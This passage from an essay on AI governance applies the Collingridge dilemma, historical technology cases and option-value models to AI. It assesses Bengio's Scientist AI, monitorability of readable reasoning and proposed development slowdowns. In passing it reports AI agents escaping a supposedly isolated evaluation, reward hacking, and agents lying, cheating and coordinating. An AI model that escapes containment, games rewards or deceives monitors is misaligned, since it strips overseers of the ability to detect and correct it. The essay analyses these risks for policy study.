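But his preferred alternative also does badly by the same arithmetic. Nuclear power supplied 9 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, down from around 17 per cent in the mid-1990s, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). That is less than 2 per cent of all energy. Solar output had been doubling about every three years, and at that pace it would match nuclear output within about a year of the 2024 figure. Geoengineering has no record as a remedy, since nobody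 has used it on a large scale and even SPICE's small balloon never flew. Fission became an established option partly because a navy and several governments had paid to develop it.

Kavlak and colleagues' estimate also provides some of the evidence about policy that Oldenziel demands, though it relies on the assumption already described. Solar panels pose a harder problem for his argument because they changed category, from an expensive substitute that needed public support to a cheap product that people buy for ordinary reasons. Anyone judging in 1990 would have had trouble telling which category they belonged to.

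Another participant in the discussion proposed a weaker version of Oldenziel's claim, that effort put into a substitute usually achieves less than the same effort put into safeguards and rules. The phase-out of leaded petrol supports this. Governments achieved it mainly through regulation, and refiners replaced the lead using methods they largely already had, without anyone needing to invent a new kind of car. The weaker claim is much harder to assess for climate change, because rules against fossil fuels become easier to pass when voters have a cheap alternative.

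### Knowledge and control compared

The table gives separate judgments of knowledge and control, as Parson does. Control here includes the legal powers, technical skill and political support that people need to act on what they know.

| Case | Early knowledge | Early control | Reversing the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water reactors | Weak. Real costs came after most orders. | Strong. The navy, the government and two manufacturers made most decisions. | Slow. A rival needs its own fuel, skills and licence. |
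| Leaded petrol | Mixed. Lead was a known poison, but the effect of small doses was in dispute. | Weak. The Surgeon General had no power to ban it. | Possible but slow, with permanent harm to some people. |
| Recombinant DNA | Very weak. Experts could not agree whether the danger was real. | Strong. Funders and a small community could stop experiments. | Easy. Funders rewrote their rules. |
| Solar power | Good on how panels worked, weak on future cost. | Moderate. Governments could pay for panels but not make them cheap. | Fairly easy. A government could end its support. |

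Better knowledge did not reliably lead to earlier action. People knew more about the dangers of lead in 1925 than about those of recombinant DNA in 1975, yet leaded petrol was allowed and the DNA research was restrained. This was mostly because Berg and his colleagues could stop their own experiments, whereas Hamilton had to persuade companies that were already making money from leaded petrol.

Strong control was not enough either. The American government had at least as much power over early reactors as it later had over genetics, but used it to get submarines to sea. A government could do the same with AI by paying for whichever design suited its armed forces or intelligence agencies, and civilian developers might then inherit a design that no one had chosen for civilian use.

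Solar power suggests that governments can act on poor forecasts if they can bear the losses from being wrong. If panels had stayed expensive, taxpayers would have lost the subsidies and been left with some overpriced electricity. Subsidizing solar power was therefore close to what Collingridge meant by a corrigible decision, although guaranteed prices usually bind a government for years.

### How chosen examples mislead

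Advocates of steering can cite solar power, but some technologies never repaid their support. Sceptics can point to fast breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they consume. Several governments spent tens of billions of dollars on them over half a century, and the IAEA lists only two in operation. Supporting them seemed sensible at the time because their backers expected uranium to become scarce.

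Suppose governments back 50 uncompetitive technologies and five eventually succeed. A researcher who looks for examples among products in use today will find the five and may conclude that patient support works, while one who looks through old budgets will find mostly failures. To estimate the chance of success, a researcher would need the whole list, including programmes that ended too early for many people to remember them.

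Whether an attempt looks like a success also depends on when it is judged. In 2000, after more than 25 years of public support for their use on the ground, solar panels produced well under 0.1 per cent of the world's electricity, and a historian could reasonably have called the policy a failure. Light-water reactors might look less entrenched in 2050 if the Wyoming plant works and others follow. Kehoe also looks easier to refute now than he was for a doctor in 1935 who had no independent measurements.

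The cases differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate a cause. Asilomar involved public money, no large industry and a small group of scientists, so it can't show which of these was essential. The cases are more useful for ruling out general claims, such as that early control is impossible or that a subsidised rival never catches up.

### Where AI differs

The most obvious difference between AI and solar power is speed. Solar power took about half a century to become cheap after the first cells were made, and the makers of silicon panels could wait because coal plants were not improving very quickly. A rival AI paradigm would have to catch up with a competitor that releases new models every few months. AI agents might also speed up work on the rival, but its developers would need access to agents and computing power as good as everyone else's.

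The number of developers is harder to compare. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so AI looks more like the reactor industry of the 1960s than the petrol trade. Parson thinks such concentration makes control easier. But these companies are private competitors, so no research council can stop their work by withholding a grant.

A technology that starts with a few people can also spread to many. Parson gives the example of gene-editing kits that hobbyists could buy for about $200. He argues that once thousands of people have such a capability at home, society can only hope for the best if it didn't intervene earlier in the research. Published model weights create a similar problem.

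Parson also classes AI as a "weakly defined" technology, one name for many activities with different risks. Rules for such a technology may cover harmless work or miss the dangerous part, and he notes that researchers easily got around clumsy attempts to ban cloning. A rule about AI in general would therefore be hard to draft well. Regulating one measurable property, such as opaque serial depth, gives the rule a better-defined target, though developers could still look for ways to follow its wording while avoiding its purpose.

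In all four cases people survived their mistakes and had time to correct at least some of them. Lead did permanent damage, but exposure fell when the petrol changed. If an AI system escaped human control and resisted correction, developers might have no comparable fix. The Asilomar scientists also relied on containment, using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, whereas OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated evaluation in July 2026. That incident was survivable, but it is a reason to give early restraint more weight for AI than the history of solar power or petrol would suggest. How much more depends on the probability of an irreversible failure, which can't be estimated from historical cases.

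## Can the right moment to act be calculated?

The right moment to act can be calculated only roughly. Economists can compare the cost of acting now with the cost of waiting to learn more, and the comparison shows which facts would change the choice. For AI, two of the most important facts are how likely people are to get a warning in time and how much it would cost them to switch designs afterwards. Nobody knows either figure, and Collingridge thought it was a mistake to express that kind of ignorance as a probability.

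### Option value

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. Two papers from 1974 brought the idea into environmental economics. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects that permanently damage nature. In both cases planners can delay building, but they can't restore the old landscape afterwards. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

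An example with invented numbers shows why. A road is worth 10, and the forest in its way is worth either 4 or 14, with equal chances. The forest is worth 9 on average, so building now gains 10 − 9 = 1. If the planners wait a year for a survey, they will build only if the forest turns out to be worth 4, and their average gain is 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3. The chance to learn is therefore worth 3 − 1 = 2. Even if traffic jams during the delay reduce the gain by 1, the planners still do better on average by waiting.

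Waiting is worthwhile here only because the planners will learn something from the survey. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, treats this opportunity to learn as a separate condition in its account of the method. Hanemann (1985) adds in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption often fails for AI, because people learn about some effects only by using it.

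Option value favours whichever course is easier to reverse. Sometimes that means acting early, because both waiting and steering can close off choices. A government that waits may find that every leading company depends on latent reasoning. A government that pushes companies into a rival paradigm makes them spend money they can't recover. The OECD gives the example of fishing fleets, which owners can't easily convert to another use. A company that loses its lead may also never regain it.

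### A model of waiting, steering and hedging

Suppose that one authority could choose for the whole AI industry. All the numbers that follow are invented, and the units are arbitrary. The default paradigm has a chance p = 0.3 of being dangerous, and if nobody remedies the danger it does L = 100 of harm. The chance that a warning comes in time is q = 0.8, and switching to an alternative at that point costs c = 40. The expected cost of waiting is

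p × [q × c + (1 − q) × L] = 0.3 × [0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100] = 15.6.

Steering to the alternative now means a loss of 10 in money and performance. The alternative may also have undiscovered faults. If these have, for example, a one-in-ten chance of causing 100 in harm, they add an expected loss of 10, which brings the total expected loss from steering to 20.

The authority could also pay 4 to keep the alternative alive, through research grants and small working versions, while everyone goes on using the default. This would reduce the cost of a late switch from 40 to 20. The total is

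4 + 0.3 × [0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100] = 14.8.

Keeping the alternative available costs the least, but the margin is too small to mean much because every input is a guess. The model is more useful for showing how the result changes with the inputs.

| Assumptions | Wait | Keep the alternative alive | Steer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 15.6 | 14.8 | 20 |
| A late switch costs 90 without a backup | 27.6 | 14.8 | 20 |
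| The chance of a timely warning is 0.6 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 20 |
| No warning comes | 30 | 34 | 20 |

If entrenchment raises the cost of a late switch to 90, steering beats waiting. Keeping the alternative alive is still best, as long as the backup cuts the switching cost to 20 as before. If the backup only halved the cost, to 45, keeping the alternative alive would come to 20.8, slightly more than steering.

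If no warning comes, the 4 spent on the backup is wasted, because nobody will know that they need it. With the starting numbers, the backup is worthwhile only if the chance of a timely warning is above two in three. Better warnings are also worth more to an authority that has a backup. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 saves it 2.4, compared with 1.8 for an authority that simply waits.

In the model, q is fixed, but the choice of design can change it. If companies adopted latent reasoning, monitors would have less to read, and q might fall. At q = 0.5, the loss is 21 from waiting and 22 from keeping the alternative alive, so steering becomes the option with the lowest loss. An authority that waits on most questions could therefore still have good reason to act early to protect readable reasoning, since its other plans depend on being warned.

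Sceptics of steering could object that the figure of 20 assumes steering works. Suppose it fails half the time, because a competitor carries on with the default and the original danger remains. If no warning comes, the expected loss from steering is then 10 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 30, the same as from waiting. This objection is close to Oldenziel's argument that people overestimate their influence. The expected loss of 10 from the alternative's faults may also be too low, since hardly anyone has used the alternative.

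In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, questions whether paying for a backup is the right hedge. He points out that people can also insure themselves by improving the leading technology until it is worth using despite its harm. Suppose each improvement adds 10 to the technology's value, and the harm, if it is real, subtracts 15. If the harm is real, the technology is worth 10 − 15 = −5 after one improvement, so people should abandon it, but 20 − 15 = 5 after two, so they should keep it. Moving researchers from the backup to the leading technology makes the second improvement more likely.

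This works when the harm has an upper limit, as it does in Gans's main model. It is a poor guide to the danger that an AI system escapes human control, because a more capable system could do more damage. In another paper, Gans favours funding neglected AI architectures, because a regulator who discovers a harm needs an alternative for people to switch to.

### Learning over time and learning from use

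Economists also disagree about how quickly society should adopt AI, and much of the disagreement comes from the assumption Hanemann identified. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that switched cannot go back. Each year without a disaster is a sign that there may never be one, so society should adopt the technology gradually, starting where it would do the least damage.

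In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster is 20 per cent at the start. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, which leaves a 37 per cent chance that it has not arrived within the first 20 years. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of a disaster after 20 quiet years as

(0.2 × 0.37) ÷ (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8) ≈ 0.08.

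In the example, the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent, it should take about 40 years to reach every sector. If it improves by 3.8 per cent, it should take almost 60. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because, in this model, its damage grows with its abilities, and its benefits grow so quickly that a few years' delay loses little by comparison. This result holds only when the damage would be larger than what the technology produces. For smaller harms, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

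Left to themselves, companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

In their model, people learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how little they use the technology. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Gans instead assumes that harms show up only when the technology is used, and sooner when more people use it.

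Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 40 per cent chance that it also does damage of 30 in each. If everyone uses it in the first period, they lose 2 on average (10 − 0.4 × 30) but find out whether the damage is real. If it is, they stop. If it isn't, which has a 60 per cent chance, they gain 10 in the second period. The expected total is −2 + 0.6 × 10 = 4, so they should try it despite the expected loss in the first period. If they could not stop, they would also face a 40 per cent chance of losing 20 in the second period, and the expected total would be 4 − 0.4 × 20 = −4.

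The argument for speed therefore depends heavily on being able to reverse adoption. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, optimists about AI should slow down, much as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. Mild pessimists may still do best to use AI on a limited scale, because they would otherwise learn nothing.

Gans doubts laboratories for practical reasons. AI might discourage students at first by making their work harder to assess, then give them new ways to learn, and a short test would detect only the discouragement. He also worries that the prospect of regulation can deter useful work, citing Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after an extension of product liability became possible.

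Which assumption is better depends on the harm. Researchers can learn a lot about latent reasoning without public use. They can calculate opaque serial depth from the plans, and OpenAI measured Astra's lower monitorability in its own tests. Dependence on companion apps better fits Gans's assumption. A government could reasonably hold back a design with hidden reasoning while allowing wide use of models whose reasoning people can read. Acemoglu and Lensman allow for a similar approach, suggesting that society might try a technology in a few sectors to learn from it.

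In both models, a quiet period counts as evidence of safety. That makes sense for a harm that people would notice, but leaded petrol damaged children for decades before researchers could show that small amounts of lead harmed them. An AI system whose faults appeared only once it was very powerful would also produce quiet years. Those years should be less reassuring when people can read less of the system's reasoning.

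### Would slowing development help?

Slower development could ease the dilemma by giving people time to learn about a design before it becomes entrenched. In the invented model, a slowdown that raised the chance of a timely warning from 0.8 to 0.95 would reduce the expected loss of waiting from 15.6 to 12.9, so it would be worthwhile if it caused no more than 2.7 in losses of its own. But *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that delay can be better than acting now only if people expect to decide better later or expect the action to become more beneficial. Entrenchment may also continue during a slowdown. If laboratories stopped training new models for a year, their customers could spend that year building products around the old ones.

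In March 2023 more than a thousand researchers and executives, including Acemoglu, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The following year, Gans wrote in Business and Finance that he saw no sign that anyone had paused.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their request appeals to option value, since governments and companies would make a small effort now to be able to slow down later. Mowshowitz supported the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, arguing that without preparation, governments and companies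 would be unable to coordinate or would have to do so by much worse means.

A laboratory has little reason to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two laboratories each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Each laboratory gains 1 more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3. A penalty of 2 for racing would make slowing down the better choice for each, but only if somebody could detect racing. Inspection is therefore one of the most useful tools the letter's signatories could ask for.

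Such tools could also come too late. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) compare AI to a pandemic, where closing borders works best before the disease spreads, when governments know least about it. They argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken as the evidence improves, because by then the intervention no longer works. A government that built the tools but waited for conclusive evidence before using them could still act too late.

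In November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published a more specific plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the plan's five principles, which include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a limit on how fast AI is used to improve AI. Under that limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh.

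A wait of this kind gives people time to find a model's faults before it can pass them on to its successor. How much they could find depends on how long the wait lasts. The two researchers from METR and Redwood Research needed three weeks to test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, so a 14-day wait would have ended before they finished. Even a 90-day wait would reveal little about effects on users that take years to appear. The speed limit itself also would not affect which design a company chose, so a laboratory could use the time to plan a model with far more looping, unless the risk assessments covered that too.

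Critics distrust the people offering to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) agreed that a race driven by commercial incentives is dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. After the November essay, Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

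Karpf's objection mainly supports having public officials enforce the rules, which a law would make possible. Sacks's objection is harder to answer, because audits and risk assessments cost a small company proportionately more than a large one and could protect leading companies from competition. The speed limit, however, would mostly restrict the companies with the strongest models.

### Can ignorance be put into numbers?

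Collingridge would have objected to calculating the right moment to act. He regarded choices about new technologies as decisions under ignorance, in which people cannot list everything that might happen and so cannot assign probabilities to all the possible outcomes. A figure such as p = 0.3 would be a guess, even though it looks like a measurement. Kolt and colleagues similarly describe AI policy as a case of deep uncertainty, in which neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will do.

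The numbers in the published models are open to this criticism too. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 per cent chance of disaster by taking the median answer to a survey of AI experts about existential risk, about 10 per cent, and doubling it to allow for lesser harms. Amodei argues in his essay that the risk depends on how developers build and test their systems, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If he is right, the models face another difficulty, because p depends partly on the decision that people are using it to make.

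A defender of the model can reply that nobody needs to know p exactly. With the other starting numbers unchanged, waiting is best if p is below 25 per cent, keeping the alternative alive is best between 25 and about 44 per cent, and steering is best above that. Two people who put the danger at 28 and 40 per cent can therefore agree to keep the alternative alive. People who refuse to state a probability still have to choose, and their choice implies a view of how likely the danger is. Stating the number lets others criticise it, and Collingridge wanted every decision to be open to criticism.

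This reply works better for uncertain figures than for outcomes that nobody thought to include. Someone comparing AI paradigms in 2014 would not have listed readable reasoning as a possible outcome, because nobody knew that neural networks would provide it. Estimating p more carefully would not have fixed that omission.

But leaving out probabilities can lead to worse decisions. In the invented model, the worst outcomes are 100 for waiting, 104 for keeping the alternative alive, and 110 for steering to an alternative that proves just as harmful. An authority that looked only at these figures would wait, merely to save the small sums it could have spent on protection. Collingridge's preference for mistakes that people can correct cheaply avoids this result, but anyone who follows it still has to judge how likely people are to notice a mistake in time.

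## When is it wise to steer AI toward a safer design?

Steering is most defensible when it aims to keep a safety property that existing systems have, and riskiest when it aims to replace a leading technology with one that hardly anyone has tested. This makes a good case for protecting readable reasoning now and for funding research on AI that has no goals of its own. There isn't yet a good case for banning fully latent models, though a company should have to notify a regulator before training a large one.

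### The proposal for a Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has offered the most detailed plan for steering AI toward a specific alternative. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers have pursued intelligence together with agency, the ability to change the world to achieve goals, because humans have both. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. People could use it for scientific research, as a guardrail that checks what AI agents are about to do, and as a safer tool for designing more powerful AI.

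One argument for acting early is based on the precautionary principle. Losing control of AI agents could be catastrophic and nobody knows how likely it is, so under this principle developers should assess the risk before taking it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how such a system would work. First, a program would rewrite ordinary sources as records of who claimed what. If a web page says that a herb cures malaria, the system would store the fact that the page made this claim, and would treat the cure itself as an open question. Suppose the system starts with a 1 per cent chance that the herb works. Pages like this one would praise the herb 90 per cent of the time if it worked and 30 per cent of the time if it didn't, because some people sell it. After reading the page, the system should put the chance at

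(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 0.03.

A model that had learned to imitate such pages might simply recommend the herb.

Next, developers would train a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate such probabilities for any statement. They would score it only against a fixed set of data, never on what happened after someone used its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. A chatbot rewarded when people like its answers can learn to flatter them, but influencing people would not raise the Predictor's score.

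Finally, ordinary code would decide whether to release each answer. It would ask the Predictor for the probability of harm if the system answers, p₁, and if it stays silent, p₀, and withhold the answer when

ln[p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] > α,

where α is a threshold that people choose. If answering raises the chance of harm from 1 to 3 per cent, the left side is about 1.12. With α set at 1, the system stays silent. If the chance rises only to 2 per cent, the left side is 0.70 and the system answers.

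This guardrail fails if the Predictor underestimates the danger. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm from this is very unlikely, because it would require coordinated underestimates across many questions, and nothing in the Predictor's training would push it to make them. In a simplified example, if harm required 20 particular mistakes, each with an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of all 20 would be 0.1²⁰. Real mistakes are rarely independent, since one error about chemistry could spoil all 20 answers. The paper's theorem relies instead on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous Predictors are, which researchers still have to test.

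The design also has gaps. Bengio and colleagues list what the rewriting program must do but have not supplied a finished one. Their argument does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the Predictor. Someone could ask the Predictor which of a hundred actions would be most likely to make a company rich, carry out the best one and ask again. The system would then pursue a goal even though the Predictor had none, but the goal would at least be in code that people could inspect. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that such extensions are a current direction of research.

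Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system. It began with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026), or about US$216 million. The money will help pay for an office in Berlin, more researchers and computing facilities in Canada (*Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026). LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for models such as Claude and Gemini (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*).

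Five days before the announcement, Bengio published *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, which traces the incidents of 2026 to how companies train their models. Models first learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then learn by trial and error to do whatever earns rewards. A more capable model is better at finding ways to earn rewards, including ways its developers did not want. Bengio expects such behaviour to become more severe unless developers change the training. He offers this as a hypothesis, and the incidents alone can't show that a Scientist AI would have avoided them.

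### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

It is possible to steer technology without replacing anything, by delaying technologies that increase a risk and speeding up those that reduce it. This is called differential technology development. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom, but the practice is much older. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests that the Mohists of ancient China were among the first to try it. They spread knowledge of how to defend cities, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical.

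In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) identify defensive, safety and substitute technologies as candidates for faster development. In AI, better-secured software would be defensive, a monitor for agents would be a safety technology, and a Scientist AI that did the agents' work would be a substitute. The same Scientist AI could also be the monitor. Companies would adopt a monitor if it were worth its cost, but they would adopt the substitute only if it did the work about as well as their agents.

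Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach requires people to anticipate a technology's effects and to influence its timing, two abilities that Collingridge thought people rarely have together. They find that both are sometimes possible, and they offer the approach as one way to generate policies, which people should then judge more broadly.

### The case against steering

Ryan Greenblatt's doubts about making a safer paradigm competitive started the dispute over solar power. He argues that other safety work also helps and is more likely to succeed. He doesn't assume that powerful AI will be a simple extension of today's systems. The sums involved support him. Companies have announced more than $200 billion for data centres, and LawZero's new money is about 0.1 per cent of that amount.

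In the same discussion, another participant replied that people choose safer technologies all the time. Chemists at first had only unstable explosives, then found ones that were both stable and powerful, and users switched. But unstable explosives killed the miners and soldiers who used them, so these users and their employers had their own reasons to want something safer. Many of the people an AI agent could harm will never be its customers.

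An alternative design can be useful even if it never becomes the dominant one. A company with no alternative has a strong motive to explain away signs that its models are dangerous, because accepting them would mean stopping. If a rival design were nearly ready, the company could admit the problem more easily. AI agents may also be able to finish research that people leave incomplete, which would make early work on an alternative more valuable if people can check the agents' work.

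Greenblatt still signed the 2025 paper on monitorability and objected to Astra's reported loop. Doubting that people can establish a new paradigm is consistent with wanting them to keep a useful feature of the present one.

Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, objects to early intervention more generally. In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, he argued that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they arise, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. He complains that scholars who cite the Collingridge dilemma call for early control but seldom explain how it would work. A strictly precautionary rule would stop every invention until its developers proved it harmless, which they could rarely do. He expects society to keep adapting and "muddle through", as it has before.

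Like Thierer, Collingridge admired muddling through, but he wanted people to choose technologies that would let them do it, whereas Thierer relies on people adapting to whatever arrives. Adapting works when people notice the harm and can still repair it. The dispute over AI is therefore largely about Thierer's exception for serious harm, because the most compelling evidence of such harm might appear only once it has occurred.

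A middle position is to fund research on several paradigms at once, so that the funder doesn't have to know which is best. Private investors already do some of this. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of AI, raised $1.03 billion for a start-up whose technology is supposed to cope better with the physical world than products like ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). That is nearly five times what the two governments promised LawZero. But investors look for designs that customers will pay for, so public money does more good where the main benefit is safety for everyone else.

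### Steering is subject to the dilemma too

A design is easiest to promote while few people use it, which is also when its supporters know least about it. If LawZero changed its plans today, it would lose some months' work. If its guardrail succeeds, thousands of companies may run their agents behind it, and insurers and regulators may come to require it. A blind spot in the Predictor would then affect all of those companies at once, and the Predictor would be slow to replace.

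The supporters may become entrenched before the technology does. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the funding partly because it strengthens the country's "sovereign AI capacity". A government with that aim might keep paying for jobs and computing facilities even if the safety results were disappointing.

Rules can go wrong in the same way. If a law required every model to write out its reasoning in English, developers could comply with text that merely looked sensible. Once inspectors and software makers had built their work around that text, they would want to keep the rule.

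Companies' spending also pushes AI toward particular designs, and companies choose those designs with as little foresight as anyone else, so these problems don't make leaving AI alone the neutral choice. Uncertainty is a reason to keep any deliberate push small, define failure beforehand and set an end date. Such cautious steering is easier to undo, partly because it often does less. Researchers may not move to a field whose funding could stop next year, and in Arthur's model a small subsidy achieves nothing once the leading technology is far enough ahead.

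### Five conditions

Let W be the expected harm if people wait, A the expected harm if they move to the alternative, and s the chance that steering actually moves them. K is what the attempt costs, whether or not it works. Steering early is better than waiting when

s × (W − A) > K.

If W is 30, A is 10 and s is one half, the attempt is worth making if it costs less than 10. Nobody can measure these quantities well, but each corresponds to something people can check.

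1. The relevant property is visible in the design. Otherwise nobody has grounds to think that A is smaller than W.
2. Entrenchment is near. If people could switch just as cheaply in five years, W would be lower and they could wait for better evidence.
3. A workable alternative exists. One that can't do the job will fail to attract users, which lowers s, or will deprive them of the benefits, which raises K.
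4. People can reverse the intervention. This limits what they lose if they have misjudged W or A.
5. Someone is able to carry it out. Without that, s is close to zero.

Some of these conditions can make up for others. If an intervention is easy to reverse, people can justify it with much weaker knowledge, which is why the early rules for recombinant DNA were reasonable. Conversely, regulators had enough evidence about leaded petrol by the 1990s to justify a permanent ban. A danger that could arrive without warning can justify acting now even when entrenchment isn't near, because either one makes waiting risky. People who only want to keep a feature don't need a new alternative, since the existing design already works.

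Steering has no benefit if nobody can act, because s multiplies the whole benefit. In that case, it is better to choose a smaller step that somebody can take. A government can fund research without its rivals' consent, but a company that gives up a profitable feature alone may achieve little. If it serves 30 of every 100 users, and 20 of those 30 leave for competitors that keep the feature, the number exposed falls only from 100 to 90. For an industry-wide limit, the ability to act also depends on legitimacy. Smaller companies will resist a rule that their largest competitors have written for themselves, and the next government may repeal it.

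The table applies the conditions to three decisions. The first is how far companies increase hidden computation in otherwise ordinary models, and the last concerns large models whose reasoning would be entirely or almost entirely hidden.

| Condition | Keep reasoning readable | Fund a non-agentic design | Restrict fully latent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible property | Partly. Engineers can calculate depth, but monitorability also falls for other reasons. | Partly. Inspectors can check how developers train it, but not yet whether goals emerge. | Partly. The depth is clear from the plans, but the danger is not. |
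| Entrenchment near | Yes, through competition. | Already advanced for agents, less so for guardrails. | Not yet, as far as outsiders know. |
| Workable alternative | Yes, today's models. | Not yet. The money is meant to produce one. | Yes, written reasoning. |
| Reversible | Yes, if the limit expires. | Yes, apart from the money spent. | A temporary rule is, but a statute is slow to repeal. |
| Someone able to act | A few companies, if they can verify one another. | Yes. Two governments have acted. | Regulators, once they have the power to demand information. |

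### Preserving readable reasoning

Leading companies should agree to keep the opaque serial depth of new models close to its present level for a year, with outside verification, then renew the limit or drop it. A legal maximum would need better evidence, but companies can make a temporary agreement without knowing exactly where the danger begins. They would keep a design that already works, and could remove the limit as soon as they found a better way to monitor their models. Readable reasoning is also worth protecting because other safety plans depend on it for warning signs.

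If OpenAI is right that greater intelligence caused most of Astra's decline in monitorability, companies that accept a depth limit would give up some performance and still lose most of the readability. That is a good reason not to present the limit as a solution, but a weaker reason to allow much deeper models, which might be able to reason without text. The limit should lapse if monitors that examine hidden states become as reliable as monitors that read text at finding faults that nobody planted, or if readable text stops helping investigators.

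### Funding a non-agentic alternative

Canada and Germany were right to fund LawZero, mainly because a mistake would do little harm, since they have restricted nobody and can stop paying if the project fails. The best early use of the money is the guardrail, which doesn't have to outcompete the agents it monitors. Replacing agents is much less likely to succeed because companies have already built so many products around them. No government should require companies to switch to a system that hasn't been shown to work.

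Before adding more money, the governments should ask for a comparison between a Scientist AI and an ordinary language model on the same monitoring job, with the same computing power. The comparison should show which catches more harmful actions for a given number of false alarms, including when an agent tries to deceive it. The 2025 paper also predicts that a Scientist AI will become safer and more accurate as it gets more computing power. LawZero can test this on successively larger models, and LawZero (2026) says computing resources donated by Nvidia will help it train and evaluate the main components at scale.

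By Greenblatt's argument, the money might do more good if spent on safeguards for existing models. Nobody has the figures to settle that, although the comparison with an ordinary monitor would provide some. Another risk is that a very capable Predictor would be valuable to people who want to build agents. LawZero could reduce this risk by keeping its strongest models private, but then outsiders would find it harder to check its claims. Thierer's objection is weaker here because developers remain free to build whatever they like.

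### Restricting an architecture nobody has built at scale

Governments should not ban fully latent models yet. Studying small ones is the best way to learn whether people can read hidden reasoning, and a broad ban would stop that research along with the dangerous work. A law would also take years to pass and perhaps as long to repeal if fears about these models proved mistaken.

Legislators should instead require a company to notify a regulator before it trains such a model above a certain size, while the company can still abandon the design cheaply. The company would have to show how it would monitor the model without readable text, and the regulator could delay the training if the evidence was poor. The rule should exempt small experiments and expire after a few years unless legislators renew it.

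Supporters of a ban would reply that a company could train a latent model in secret, or that one country's regulator can't stop a laboratory in another, but a ban would have the same weaknesses. Opponents of steering would point out that any size threshold is partly arbitrary, that developers would design models to fall just below it, and that companies would have to reveal valuable secrets to officials. The regulator could limit how much companies reveal by asking for depth and test results rather than full designs. A temporary ban would be justified if a leading company announced plans to train a large latent model and could not show any working way to monitor it. The new design would then be close to becoming entrenched, and the existing design would still be available.
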